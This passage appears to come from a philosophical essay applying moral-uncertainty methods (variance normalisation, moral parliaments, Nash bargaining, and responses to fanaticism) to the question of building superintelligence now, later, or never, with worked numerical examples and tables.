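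That restriction can reverse the result in the three-view case. MacAskill and colleagues propose first putting comparable theories on their shared scale, then giving the whole group the same variance as each remaining theory. In the choice between building now and forgoing, the classical scores have a variance of 506.25 and the strict negative ones 6.25. If the group's variance is the average of the two, its standard deviation is about 16. The two utilitarian theories together then favour building by (0.4 × 45 − 0.25 × 5)/16, or about 1.05, while the common-sense view favours forgoing by 0.35 × 2 = 0.7. Building now wins, although 60% of the credence is in views that favour forgoing.

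Another reply is to adopt the broad form, which lets a theory have more at stake in one decision than in another. Suppose a person with equal credence in two theories faces one choice about superintelligence and another about an unrelated matter. On the first theory, the choice about superintelligence has ten times as much at stake as the other, and on the second theory the reverse is true. If the person normalises each choice separately, both are ties. If they normalise over the two together, the first theory settles the choice about superintelligence and the second theory settles the other. This is an improvement, but it doesn't help with Dudeism, on which nothing matters very much, because broad normalisation would still enlarge its scores until they were as spread out as Singer's.

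MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord allow that a person might deliberately reduce a theory's influence, even if it really has much more at stake than the others, so that it doesn't control nearly every decision. They disagree with one another about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare, but they think it clearly matters for this purpose. Baker's objection is strongest here, because someone who takes this approach knows that the stakes differ and disregards the difference. Treating an extreme theory's stakes as exactly equal to those of every other theory seems much harder to justify than limiting its influence.

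Baker doubts that any rule based on maximising an average can take stakes into account without letting high-stakes theories dominate, and suggests that a rule with a different structure might do better. One candidate is bargaining between theories, but Greaves finds in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that bargaining is also insensitive to differences in stakes between theories when there are only two options.

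## What a moral parliament would agree to

To use a moral parliament, a person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. Someone with 30% credence in strict negative utilitarianism gives it 30 seats out of 100, then does whatever the parliament decides. Unlike variance normalisation, which puts the theories' scores on one scale and averages them, this method needs no common scale.

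### Delegates who expect a lottery

The idea of a moral parliament first appeared in Nick Bostrom's blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009), which offers it as a metaphor rather than a finished theory. Bostrom imagines a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on most issues to get their way on the one they care about most. The person might then donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

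Ordinary majority voting gives delegates little reason to make such deals, because a majority can win every vote without conceding anything. Bostrom therefore supposes that the delegates believe each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes actually always wins.

Suppose in the running example someone has 60% credence in classical utilitarianism and 40% in strict negative utilitarianism. If all delegates vote for their favourite option, they expect a 60% chance of building now and a 40% chance of forgoing. Classical delegates score this lottery at 0.6 × 45 = 27, and strict negative delegates score it at 0.6 × −5 = −3. Classical delegates score building later at 39.5, and strict negative delegates score it at −0.5, so both groups would rather vote for it. Under majority rule, the classical delegates would have chosen to build now.

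*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops this version and applies it to a choice of dinner. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a ban on pork. The pie is best under her most probable theory, and the linguine is the option most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes.

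These compromises depend on the delegates being wrong about how their parliament works. Newberry and Ord reply that the delegates are imaginary, so we can make them as ignorant as we like. That makes the model consistent, but it doesn't explain why a real person should act on concessions that a better-informed majority would have refused.

### The Nash bargaining solution

When several compromises are possible, we need a rule for choosing among them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what happens if the delegates fail to agree. An option, or a lottery over options, is eligible only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point on every theory. For each eligible option or lottery, we raise its gain over the disagreement point on each theory to the power of the person's credence in that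 theory, then multiply the results. We choose the option or lottery with the highest product.

If p is the credence in strict negative utilitarianism and the rest is in classical utilitarianism, the product is

(classical gain)^(1 − p) × (strict negative gain)^p.

Doubling all of one theory's scores multiplies every product by the same number, so it doesn't change the winner. The rule therefore gives the same answer whether someone writes a suffering weight of 100 as H − 100S or as H/100 − S. Splitting a theory into two identical versions also makes no difference, because their exponents add up to the original one.

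Real negotiators can predict what will happen if talks fail, but a person's moral theories don't literally negotiate, so someone has to choose that outcome, called the disagreement point. Greaves uses a lottery over the theories' favourite options, in which each option's chance equals the credence that it is best. In the running example, the lottery gives building now a chance of 1 − p and forgoing a chance of p.

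### A choice between now and never

Suppose again that nobody can build later, and that p is 30%. The disagreement point is then a lottery with a 70% chance of building now and a 30% chance of forgoing. Strict negative delegates would reject any lottery with a higher chance of building, and classical delegates would reject any with a lower chance. They have nothing to trade, so the Nash solution is the disagreement point. As with variance normalisation, the size of the stakes makes no difference.

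Many people dislike this kind of answer even when much less is at stake. In Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, someone has 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and 90% that they should not. A lottery would have them push him with 10% probability. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

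The best defence of randomising is that the results average out over many decisions. If a million donors each drew lots between two charities, with odds matching their credences, the money would be divided roughly in proportion to those credences. A civilisation that makes one permanent decision about superintelligence gets no such averaging. Repeating the lottery each generation would not help, because a single draw in favour of building would be irreversible. Even with 90% credence in strict negative utilitarianism, the chance that ten generations in a row would draw "forgo" is only about 35%.

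Kaczmarek and colleagues also describe a version without randomising, in which the person takes the option with the largest chance in the agreed lottery. With only two options, this means forgoing superintelligence whenever p is above 50%. The choice still doesn't depend on how much is at stake.

### When building later is possible

Once the delegates can also choose to build later, they have something to trade. On classical utilitarianism, the disagreement lottery scores 45(1 − p), so building later gains 39.5 − 45(1 − p) = 45p − 5.5 over the lottery. On strict negative utilitarianism, the lottery scores −5(1 − p), and building later gains 4.5 − 5p over it.

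At equal credences, these gains are 17 and 2, and their product is 34. (The exponents are equal, so leaving them out doesn't affect the ranking.) Moving a tenth of the probability from building later to building now changes the gains to 17.55 and 1.55, for a product of 27.2. Moving it to forgoing instead changes them to 13.05 and 2.05, for a product of 26.8. Building later for certain is therefore the Nash solution.

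To find the range of credences for which this holds, consider moving a tiny probability from building later to building now. For each unit of probability moved, the classical gain rises by 5.5 and the strict negative gain falls by 4.5. The product rises only if the first change, as a share of the existing gain and weighted by credence, is larger than the second:

(1 − p) × 5.5/(45p − 5.5) > p × 4.5/(4.5 − 5p).

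The two sides are equal when 175p² + 27.5p − 24.75 = 0, which gives p ≈ 31%. Moving probability towards forgoing costs classical delegates 39.5 per unit and gains strict negative delegates 0.5. It raises the product only if

p × 0.5/(4.5 − 5p) > (1 − p) × 39.5/(45p − 5.5),

and the two sides are equal at p ≈ 72%. Between these credences the delegates agree to build later for certain. Outside them, the solution is a lottery.

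| Credence in strict negative utilitarianism | Build now | Build later | Forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| 20% | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| 31% to 72% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 80% | 0% | 58% | 42% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Above 72%, forgoing gains a share because the classical delegates' bargaining position is weak. At 80%, they score the disagreement lottery at only 9, so they would gain 30.5 points from a guarantee of building later. Strict negative delegates would gain only half a point from that guarantee, so they can insist on a chance of forgoing in return for agreeing.

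A person who takes the option with the largest share would build now if their credence in strict negative utilitarianism is below about 20%, build later if it is between about 20% and 82%, and forgo superintelligence if it is higher. Expected choiceworthiness with a shared unit of suffering puts these thresholds at 55% and 98.75%, so the parliament favors waiting and forgoing at considerably lower credences. If a theory with a suffering weight of 100 replaces strict negative utilitarianism, building later is the certain outcome when credence in that theory is between about 31% and 86%.

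### What the delegates would trade

By agreeing to build later, classical delegates give up 5.5 of the 45 points they would get from building now, in exchange for a 90% lower chance of astronomical suffering. At equal credences, the parliament would trade away more flourishing to reduce that chance further. Suppose stricter safeguards would cut it from 0.5% to 0.1%, but also lower the chance of flourishing from 40% to 37.6%. This option scores 37.5 for classical delegates and −0.1 for the others, so their gains are 15 and 2.4. The product of these gains is 36, higher than the 34 for building later with ordinary safeguards. By contrast, expected choiceworthiness would favour building now, given the same credences and a shared unit of suffering.

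Strict negative delegates would see no value in safeguards that only made flourishing more likely, so they would need to be selective about which ones they accepted. Gloor warns that some work on giving AI the right goals could add to the danger by producing near misses. An AI meant to create as many happy minds as possible, but with a flawed idea of happiness, might create vast numbers of suffering ones. An AI with goals unrelated to human values would have less reason to create minds at all. Gloor therefore favours work aimed at preventing the worst failures, such as making systems that people can still correct after finding a mistake.

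Gloor also argues for compromise without relying on moral uncertainty. People with different values can usually achieve more by cooperating than by obstructing each other, so each should give some extra weight to projects the others value and avoid those that would harm the others' aims. Gloor mainly discusses preventing human extinction, rather than forgoing superintelligence, and advises people focused on suffering not to make extinction more likely and people working to prevent extinction to help reduce s-risks too. A committed classical utilitarian could accept this advice without any credence in a suffering-focused view. In bargaining between real people, though, influence depends on power and numbers rather than on how plausible their theories are.

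Kaczmarek and colleagues show what happens without such cooperation. Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong. If she divides her savings between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Giving everything to a charity that distributes malaria nets would be better under both theories, although it isn't the best option under either. Similarly, a donor who funded both a company racing to build superintelligence and a campaign to ban it might achieve very little, even though both sets of delegates would have preferred to fund safeguards.

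When theories recommend causes that don't conflict, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory control of a share of a person's money equal to the person's credence in that theory. The theories' delegates can spend their shares separately or make deals. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets donors set their credences in different worldviews, which include attitudes to risk as well as moral theories, and choose a procedure for dividing funds among charitable projects. The tool could help someone divide a budget between s-risk research and other causes, but a civilisation can't divide the choice of whether to build superintelligence in the same way.

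Delegates can also trade across separate issues. In a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common sense slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes the killing. If Jenny considers both choices together, the delegates agree that she should let the two die and fund the reduction of extinction risk, because each side then gets its way on the issue it considers more important. Similarly, suffering-focused delegates might accept building superintelligence in return for an end to factory farming or strong legal protection for digital minds, if those measures prevented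 enough suffering.

Deals can depend on evidence too. Suppose that nobody can build later, but that research will soon reveal whether building now carries no chance of astronomical suffering or a 10% chance. The two findings are equally likely, so the average is still 5%. At equal credences, the disagreement lottery scores 22.5 on classical utilitarianism and −2.5 on strict negative utilitarianism. Agreeing to build only if the research finds no danger scores 25 and 0, which is better on both. (The exact Nash solution adds a 19% chance of building even if the research finds danger.)

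### Keeping the bargain

If the research found a 10% chance of astronomical suffering, building would still score 40 on classical utilitarianism and forgoing would score 0, so the classical delegates would have a strong reason to break their promise.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, considers a similar problem. Someone would rather eat meat than salad, but has 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% that it is fine. Plant suggests that the person could eat the salad and, in return, later do more of what the theory that permits meat recommends. The delegates for that theory could instead use their 60% majority to order the meat, but Plant expects them to hold back in most cases because they may need the other delegates' cooperation in future.

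This reason for restraint is much weaker for superintelligence, because once a civilisation has built it, suffering-focused delegates may have no later decision in which to retaliate. They should therefore insist that developers put the safeguards in place before building, rather than accept a promise to add them afterwards. Changes of mind could also make the agreement harder to defend. If credence in strict negative utilitarianism falls from 40% to 5% during the delay, its delegates will have few seats left.

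Plant also doubts that internal bargaining can explain the value of moral learning. Each delegate is certain of their own theory, so none expects to learn anything from moral philosophy. They care about further study only because it might change the number of seats they hold. Yet the chance to learn how much suffering matters is one of the better reasons for delaying an irreversible decision. Plant suggests adding undecided delegates, who would value such research, but leaves open how they would bargain.

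### How the agenda changes the outcome

The parliament's choice also depends on how the decision is divided into questions. Suppose the delegates in the running example, with equal credences, first decide whether to build at all and then, if so, whether to build now or later. Each question has only two answers, so the Nash solution to each is a coin toss. This gives a 50% chance of forgoing, a 25% chance of building now and a 25% chance of building later, which scores about 21.1 on classical utilitarianism and −1.4 on strict negative utilitarianism. If the delegates instead consider all three options together, they choose to build later, which scores better on both theories, at 39.5 and −0.5.

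Newberry and Ord argue that handling decisions separately can lead to a series of choices that is worse than another series according to every theory. A single decision about everything a person will ever do would avoid this, but they think nobody could work it out.

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that the agenda contain every plan the person can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily make both her choices at once, so she should. The rule also seems right for building later, which it puts on the same agenda as building now and forgoing. But it's unclear whether anyone can decide to forgo superintelligence permanently, because a government that passes a ban can't stop a later government from repealing it.

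### Choosing what happens if talks fail

The disagreement point can matter even more than the agenda. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several alternatives to the lottery over favourite options. One gives each theory the worst score it assigns to any serious option, which is 0 for classical utilitarianism and −5 for strict negative utilitarianism. Another is doing nothing, which here could mean forgoing superintelligence. Someone who expects companies to race ahead unless people agree to stop them might use building now as the disagreement point.

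| Disagreement point | Result in the running example |
|---|---|
| Lottery over favourite options | Build later for certain from 31% to 72% credence in strict negative utilitarianism |
| Each theory's worst score | Build later for certain from 12% to 90% |
| Forgo | Forgo, given any credence in strict negative utilitarianism |
| Build now | Build now, given any credence in classical utilitarianism |

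The last two results follow because the rule never makes any theory worse off than it would be at the disagreement point. If that point is forgoing superintelligence, strict negative delegates can veto every kind of building, however few they are. If it is building now, classical delegates can veto every delay. Neither disagreement point seems fair, since choosing it amounts to choosing the outcome. The lottery over favourites doesn't favour either side in advance.

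Even that lottery rewards extreme demands. A plan with a 66% chance of flourishing and a 20% chance of astronomical suffering would score 46 on classical utilitarianism, one point more than building now, and −20 on strict negative utilitarianism. It would become the classical delegates' favourite and replace building now in the disagreement lottery, so failing to agree would be much worse for the strict negative delegates. The range in which the delegates build later for certain would move from 31–72% to about 46–85%, although they would never choose the new plan within that range. The reckless plan that distorted variance normalisation has no effect here, because it is nobody's favourite.

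### Coin tosses as compromises

With equal credences and no option of building later, the Nash rule ranks building now and forgoing equally, but ranks a coin toss between them higher. This violates the independence axiom of standard decision theory, which implies that a lottery between two equally good options is no better than either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't consider this a decisive objection, because any rule that really differs from maximising expected choiceworthiness must violate some axiom of that theory.

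Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are more troubled by the reason for the violation. Maximising the Nash product is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. Logarithms penalise small gains heavily, so the rule disfavours options that do badly on any one theory. But each theory's expected score is calculated first, so this builds in caution about which theory is true but not about what will happen. A certain, middling future that scored 22.5 on classical utilitarianism and −2.5 on strict negative utilitarianism would rank equal to the coin toss. They observe that people who want to divide their donations between two charities would not usually be equally happy to toss a coin and give everything to one.

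The same point weakens an argument for parliaments. Newberry and Ord object that maximising expected choiceworthiness tends to recommend extreme options, and can never recommend some compromises, whatever the credences and the exchange rate between theories. In the running example, it could never recommend a compromise that scored 20 and −3. But the coin toss scores better on both theories, at 22.5 and −2.5, so delegates who expected a lottery would also reject that compromise. Building later can win under either approach, and the approaches differ mainly in how much credence in each theory this requires.

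Greaves adds that the Nash rule breaks down if a person has any credence in a theory that scores all options equally. The gain on that theory is always zero, so every product is zero and the rule can't rank the options. Someone with 1% credence that nothing matters would get no advice about superintelligence. Leaving such theories out of the parliament solves this problem, but the bargaining model doesn't explain why they should be left out.

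Greaves concludes in the same talk that the approach is, if anything, slightly inferior to maximising expected choiceworthiness. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively reached a similar verdict in the 2019 version of their paper. They thought the most plausible remaining argument for bargaining was that it does more to stop theories with tiny credences and enormous stakes from controlling a decision. The 2024 published version leaves open whether bargaining is better or worse than structural methods such as variance normalisation.

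## When small credences in extreme views decide the choice

Suppose someone comes to suspect that happiness adds no value and that suffering is a million times as bad as classical utilitarians think. Their new theory is strict negative utilitarianism with every score multiplied by a million, so in the running example building now scores −5 million, building later −500,000 and forgoing 0. It still ranks the options as before. If p is the person's credence in this theory and the rest is in classical utilitarianism, MEC scores building now at

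(1 − p) × 45 − p × 5,000,000,

which is below 0 once p is above about 9 in a million. Above about 79 in a million, forgoing beats building later too. Before the multiplication, these thresholds were 90% and 98.75%.

This is fanaticism: a tiny credence or probability decides a choice because the stakes attached to it are enormous.

### Where the influence comes from

In the classic example, Pascal's Mugging, a mugger promises to create an astronomical amount of good in return for a wallet. Someone who maximises expected value should hand it over if the promise is big enough, however unlikely it is to be kept. The probability of the outcome is tiny in that example, and moral uncertainty plays no part. In the calculation above, the terrible outcome has a 5% chance, but the credence in the moral theory is tiny.

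Infinite stakes make the problem worse, because any credence above zero can then decide the choice. Lexical views are the obvious case. Scoring the worst suffering at minus infinity doesn't represent them well, because a civilisation without superintelligence also contains some of it, so all three options would score minus infinity. It is better to give each option two numbers, one for severe suffering and one for everything else, and use the second only to break ties. The first number is −5 for building now, −0.5 for building later and −0.0000001 for forgoing. Multiplying these by any credence above zero keeps them in the same order, so if the other theories affect only the second number, forgoing wins whether the credence in the lexical view is 50% or one in a trillion.

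A small credence can also settle a choice harmlessly. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) describe a theory with a credence of 1% that breaks a tie between two theories that have equal credence and disagree equally strongly. They don't count this as fanaticism. They object to rules that let theories with very little credence decide the choice no matter what the other theories recommend.

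### Long shots in favour of building

The same arithmetic can favour building superintelligence. Forethought compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. A classical utilitarian should take the gamble, because the utopia fills only one solar system. Suppose again that the flourishing future in the running example holds a billion times as much happiness as humanity would have without superintelligence. A 0.001% chance of that future then gives 10,000 times as much expected happiness as forgoing superintelligence.

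A small credence in an extreme view can also decide the choice for people who are almost certain of strict negative utilitarianism. Suppose such a person has a one-in-a-million credence in classical utilitarianism with its scores multiplied by a million. Building now then scores about 45 − 5 = 40, building later about 39.5 − 0.5 = 39, and forgoing 0. Under MEC, this person should build now.

MEC cannot evaluate an option if a person has some credence in a theory on which it is infinitely right and some in a theory on which it is infinitely wrong, because its expected choiceworthiness is then undefined. MacAskill and colleagues think a person should have both credences about every option, which in their words "simply breaks MEC".

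One repair is to choose the option for which the probability of an infinite good most exceeds the probability of an infinite bad. Baker objects that this rule gives no weight to finite outcomes. It would rank near-certain suffering on an enormous scale above a guaranteed astronomical good if the first option had a slightly higher chance of an infinite good.

Using pairs of numbers also avoids undefined results, but the fanaticism remains. The counterpart to Crisp's pessimist is an optimist who thinks some bliss is too good for any suffering to outweigh. Suppose that all the happiness and suffering in the running example are of these supreme kinds, and that a unit of the happiness matters as much to the optimist as a unit of the suffering does to the pessimist. A person with a little credence in each view should build now if their credence in the pessimist's view is less than 2.2 times their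 credence in the optimist's, build later if it is between 2.2 and 80 times as high, and forgo superintelligence if it is more than 80 times as high. If their credence is 100 in a billion in the pessimist's view and one in a billion in the optimist's, they should forgo superintelligence, and the other 99.99999% of their credence does not affect the choice.

### Accepting fanaticism

One response is to accept these results. The best argument for this is that every way of avoiding them has serious problems of its own.

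Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. That trade seems good, and so does the next, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 such trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

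Anyone who evaluates gambles on tiny chances of vast payoffs must take one of three positions. They can be reckless, and give up any sure good for a tiny enough chance of a vast enough one. They can be timid, and at some point refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or they can deny that if each gamble in a series is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first.

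Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity conflicts with some easy judgements. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. It would clearly be better if a winning ticket usually saved 10,000, even if in 1% of wins the machinery failed and saved only 999. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the main prize by ten and saving one fewer life if the machinery fails, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If each change is an improvement, the final raffle is better than the first. A timid theory implies that the final raffle is not better in some case of the same form.

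Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* adds that people who reject fanaticism must let remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt, change how they rank their options. They must also either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Wilkinson finds fanaticism highly plausible by comparison, and defends the argument from ancient Egypt against more recent objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against fanaticism, in their full generality, conflict with the principles that preferences shouldn't run in circles, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse.

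These arguments concern gambles in general, not superintelligence, but a similar one applies to suffering. A person might face a chance of less than one in 10^21 of 10^50,000 years of agony. The devil then offers his trades in reverse, so that each one cuts the agony to a tenth and makes it very slightly more likely. Each trade seems worth making, but accepting them all makes a year of agony certain. To avoid that result, the person must refuse at least one trade. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even harder to defend here, because additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. If so, fanaticism about s-risks is harder to escape than fanaticism about flourishing.

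Accepting recklessness also has troubling implications. Someone who would trade any finite good for a tiny chance of a large enough finite one should also trade it for the same chance of an infinite one, since that is better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could use their resources to create a utopia, but if they were obsessed with infinity, they would probably keep looking for infinite value instead, perhaps forever. Baker adds that people who accept fanaticism about moral theories should make research into infinite-stakes theories a top priority, which would lead them to study comparative religion and mysticism.

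A person can't avoid recklessness simply by doubting it, at least if they treat moral uncertainty as MEC does. Suppose that each theory they find possible ranks gambles by expected utility, that they do too, and that they prefer one option to another whenever every theory ranks it at least as high and some theory ranks it higher. Beckstead and Thomas use a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi to show that the person's utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

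u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where all the weights α are positive. If the theories agree that more of some good is better, and one theory's utility for it grows without limit, the sum does as well, however small that theory's weight is. The proof makes no assumption about how the theories' units compare. It shows only that some stakes would be large enough for a reckless theory to dominate, though, and not that the stakes of superintelligence are.

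Even someone who accepts fanaticism would find it hard to act on, because the choice can depend on differences in credence too small for anyone to judge. If the values that strict negative utilitarianism assigns are multiplied by a million, the best choice is to build superintelligence now at a credence of one in a million in that view, to build it later at ten in a million, and to forgo it at a hundred in a million.

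### Ignoring tiny probabilities and credences

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Someone who ignored credences below one in 10,000 could dismiss the multiplied theory at a credence of 79 in a million.

But the result depends on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. A person with 1% credence in lexical views might divide it among 200 views with slightly different thresholds for severe suffering. Each would have a credence of one in 20,000, so the person would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking the possible results from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes at each end, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. The 200 views would then count together, because building ranks near the bottom under all of them.

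The repaired rule still gives too much weight to its cut-off. It treats a chance of creating 10^80 good lives that falls just below the cut-off as no better than a chance of creating one life that is two trillionths of a percent more likely and falls just above it. A long shot at one in 9,999 is also above the cut-off, so it can still decide the choice if its payoff is large enough, just as it could before. Baker also cites the objection that someone following the rule would treat a penny with a tiny chance of doom attached as a free penny. This objection seems especially serious for s-risks.

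A related proposal is to ignore theories that we know to be false, even if we have some credence in them. That may deal with the mugger, whose story we arguably know to be a lie. Baker replies that we don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. One such theory is absolutism, which forbids acts such as murder whatever the consequences. Jacob Ross suggested that people should have zero or infinitesimal credence in theories this extreme. MacAskill and colleagues answer that if we had zero credence in absolutism, no evidence could change our minds, yet we would have reason to reconsider if all our intellectual peers came to accept it after long reflection. Lexical views about suffering also have thoughtful defenders, so a credence of exactly zero in them would be hard to justify.

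### Limiting the stakes

If there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, no stakes could be large enough to make up for a very tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas object that people near such a limit would make strange choices. Suppose that 10 billion years of happy life take someone almost to the upper limit, and they must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives them 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives them 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. On this view, they should choose the first, because the extra second of misery matters more than the extra happy years.

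Applying the limit only to the difference humanity makes would stop distant galaxies and the ancient past from affecting the ranking. But Forethought points out that such views violate stochastic dominance. They can rank one option above another that has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value and a better chance of reaching some.

Baker argues that even a person who finds a bounded theory the most plausible can't rule out every theory on which value is unlimited. Under moral uncertainty, the unlimited theories then dominate the person's choice, even if the person gives them little credence. Risk-weighted expected utility doesn't solve this either, because a cautious person gives a small chance of disaster more weight than its probability alone would.

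Baker also considers putting the limit in the decision rule instead of in the theories. The person converts each theory's score x into a utility, for instance

U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100),

a curve that is nearly straight around 0 and levels off at 100 and −100. They then average the utilities. In Baker's example, one option scores 10 on a moderate theory and 5 on an extreme one, while another scores 5 and a million. With 0.001% credence in the extreme theory, MEC prefers the second option by about 15 to 10. Averaging utilities prefers the first by about 10 to 5.

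This works less well for superintelligence. The table applies Baker's curve to classical utilitarianism and to strict negative utilitarianism multiplied by a million.

| Option | Classical: score | Classical: utility | Multiplied strict negative: score | Multiplied strict negative: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 45 | 42.2 | −5,000,000 | −100 |
| Build later | 39.5 | 37.6 | −500,000 | −100 |
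| Forgo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The credence needed to prefer forgoing to building now is about 30%, up from 9 in a million. The drawback is that both ways of building end up at the floor on the strict view. Safeguards that cut expected suffering by 90% therefore make no difference on that view, and building later is never the best option, whatever the credences. In a similar case from Baker, stakes of 100,000 on one theory and 10,000 on another both become about 100, so a slightly higher credence in the second theory outweighs stakes ten times as large.

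Someone who takes uncertainty seriously should also doubt whether to use such a curve at all, because they should doubt whether averaging utilities or averaging scores is the right rule. If they weigh the two rules by how much is at stake under each, plain MEC gets far more weight, and the fanaticism returns in the choice between rules. Baker suggests that one could avoid this by denying that any further rule governs uncertainty about decision rules. People should then follow the correct rule, even if they don't know which it is. That is consistent, but it gives little help to a civilisation trying to decide what to do.

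### Comparing the theories in more than one way

MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that fanaticism is a problem for decisions under any kind of uncertainty, so whatever solves it for ordinary gambles will probably solve it for moral ones. They also offer two replies specific to moral theories, using a case they call Doug's Lie. Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone else. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which scores the lie at about +10, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying, which scores it at minus infinity. Under MEC, he should not lie, which seems absurd.

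Their first reply is that the absolutist theory may only rank options, without implying that one wrong is any number of times as bad as another. Doug could then use a voting rule that scores each option by how many others it beats, which involves no infinite values. This reply suits a ban on lying better than a lexical view about suffering, because a lexical view usually does compare amounts. It can hold, for example, that 5 units of agony are ten times as bad as half a unit.

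Their other reply is that Doug need not assume the two theories agree on the value of saving a life. The theories could instead agree on how wrong the lie is, in which case saving a life has only infinitesimal value on the absolutist theory. MacAskill and colleagues find this comparison less natural but not certainly mistaken, so they suggest that Doug divide his credence in utilitarianism between two versions. In one, saving lives counts only towards the second number of a pair. In the other, it counts towards the first number, where the lie scores +99, compared with −1 under absolutism. Doug should then lie if his credence in that version is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism.

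The same approach works for a lexical view in the running example. Suppose a person has some credence in a version of classical utilitarianism that agrees with the lexical view on how bad severe suffering is. This version's 45 for building now then counts towards the first number, where the lexical view has −5. Building now beats forgoing if the person's credence in this version is more than 1/9 of their credence in the lexical view, and building later beats forgoing if it is more than 1/79.

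For someone with 1% credence in the lexical view, these amount to credences of about 0.11% and 0.013%. Those are small requirements, and it is more natural to assume that theories agree on the badness of agony than on the wrongness of a lie. So a small credence in a lexical view doesn't by itself require anyone to forgo superintelligence. It would if the person were certain that the theories agree on the value of happiness rather than the badness of agony.

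However, under the proposal, two opposing small credences decide the choice instead of one. The person's credence in the other version of classical utilitarianism, perhaps 98%, still only breaks ties.

### Amplified theories

The theory at the start of this section is an amplified version of strict negative utilitarianism. It makes the same recommendations for the same reasons, but under it everything matters a million times as much. Each such multiple is a separate theory on MacAskill and colleagues' universal scale.

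Baker argues that this makes fanaticism very hard to avoid. People usually choose between moral theories by what they recommend, how they explain it and how simple they are. An amplified theory does about as well as the original on all of these, so only raw intuition could rule it out. Baker also argues that we can't know that every sufficiently amplified version is false. If a theory counts as fanatical once its stakes reach some multiple k, a person who rejects the version at k could easily have rejected the one just below k on the same grounds. Baker thinks a judgement with so little margin for error can't be knowledge.

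MacAskill and colleagues hold that credences should change as little as possible to accommodate new arguments. Someone persuaded that suffering is worse than they thought has reason to revise its value by about as much as the argument supports, but no particular reason to multiply it by a million. This principle gives amplified theories a low but nonzero credence.

A theory's expected stakes depend heavily on how low the credence in its amplified versions is. Suppose there is an endless series of these versions, each with ten times the stakes of the one before. If each is half as credible as the one before, the stakes grow faster than the credences shrink, so the expected stakes are infinite. If each is only a hundredth as credible, the expected stakes are just 10% higher than they would be without any amplification.

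Classical utilitarianism can be amplified too. If we spread our credence in it over its amplified versions in the same way, its expected stakes also rise by 10%, and the thresholds in the running example stay at 90% and 98.75%. Amplification therefore favours forgoing superintelligence only if there is more reason to amplify suffering-focused theories than classical utilitarianism. Horror at what torture is like might be such a reason, but the mere possibility of multiplying a theory's stakes by a million is not, because it exists for every theory. This reply fails if credences fall so slowly as the multiplier grows that the expected stakes are infinite on both sides, because MEC then again gives no answer.

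Baker concludes that fanaticism makes maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) considerably less plausible than its rivals, such as following one's most probable theory or using a moral parliament. Amplification also doesn't affect variance normalisation or the Nash bargaining solution, but only because they also ignore real differences in stakes.

### Trimmed means and medians

Szabo and colleagues look for rules that keep a common scale but limit the influence of extreme theories. They call a rule k-fanatical if new theories with a total credence of at most k can always take over, whatever the existing theories and options are. New theories take over if the final ranking is the one they would produce alone and differs from the one the existing theories would produce alone. A rule is Pascalian if it is k-fanatical for every k between 0 and 50%, however small.

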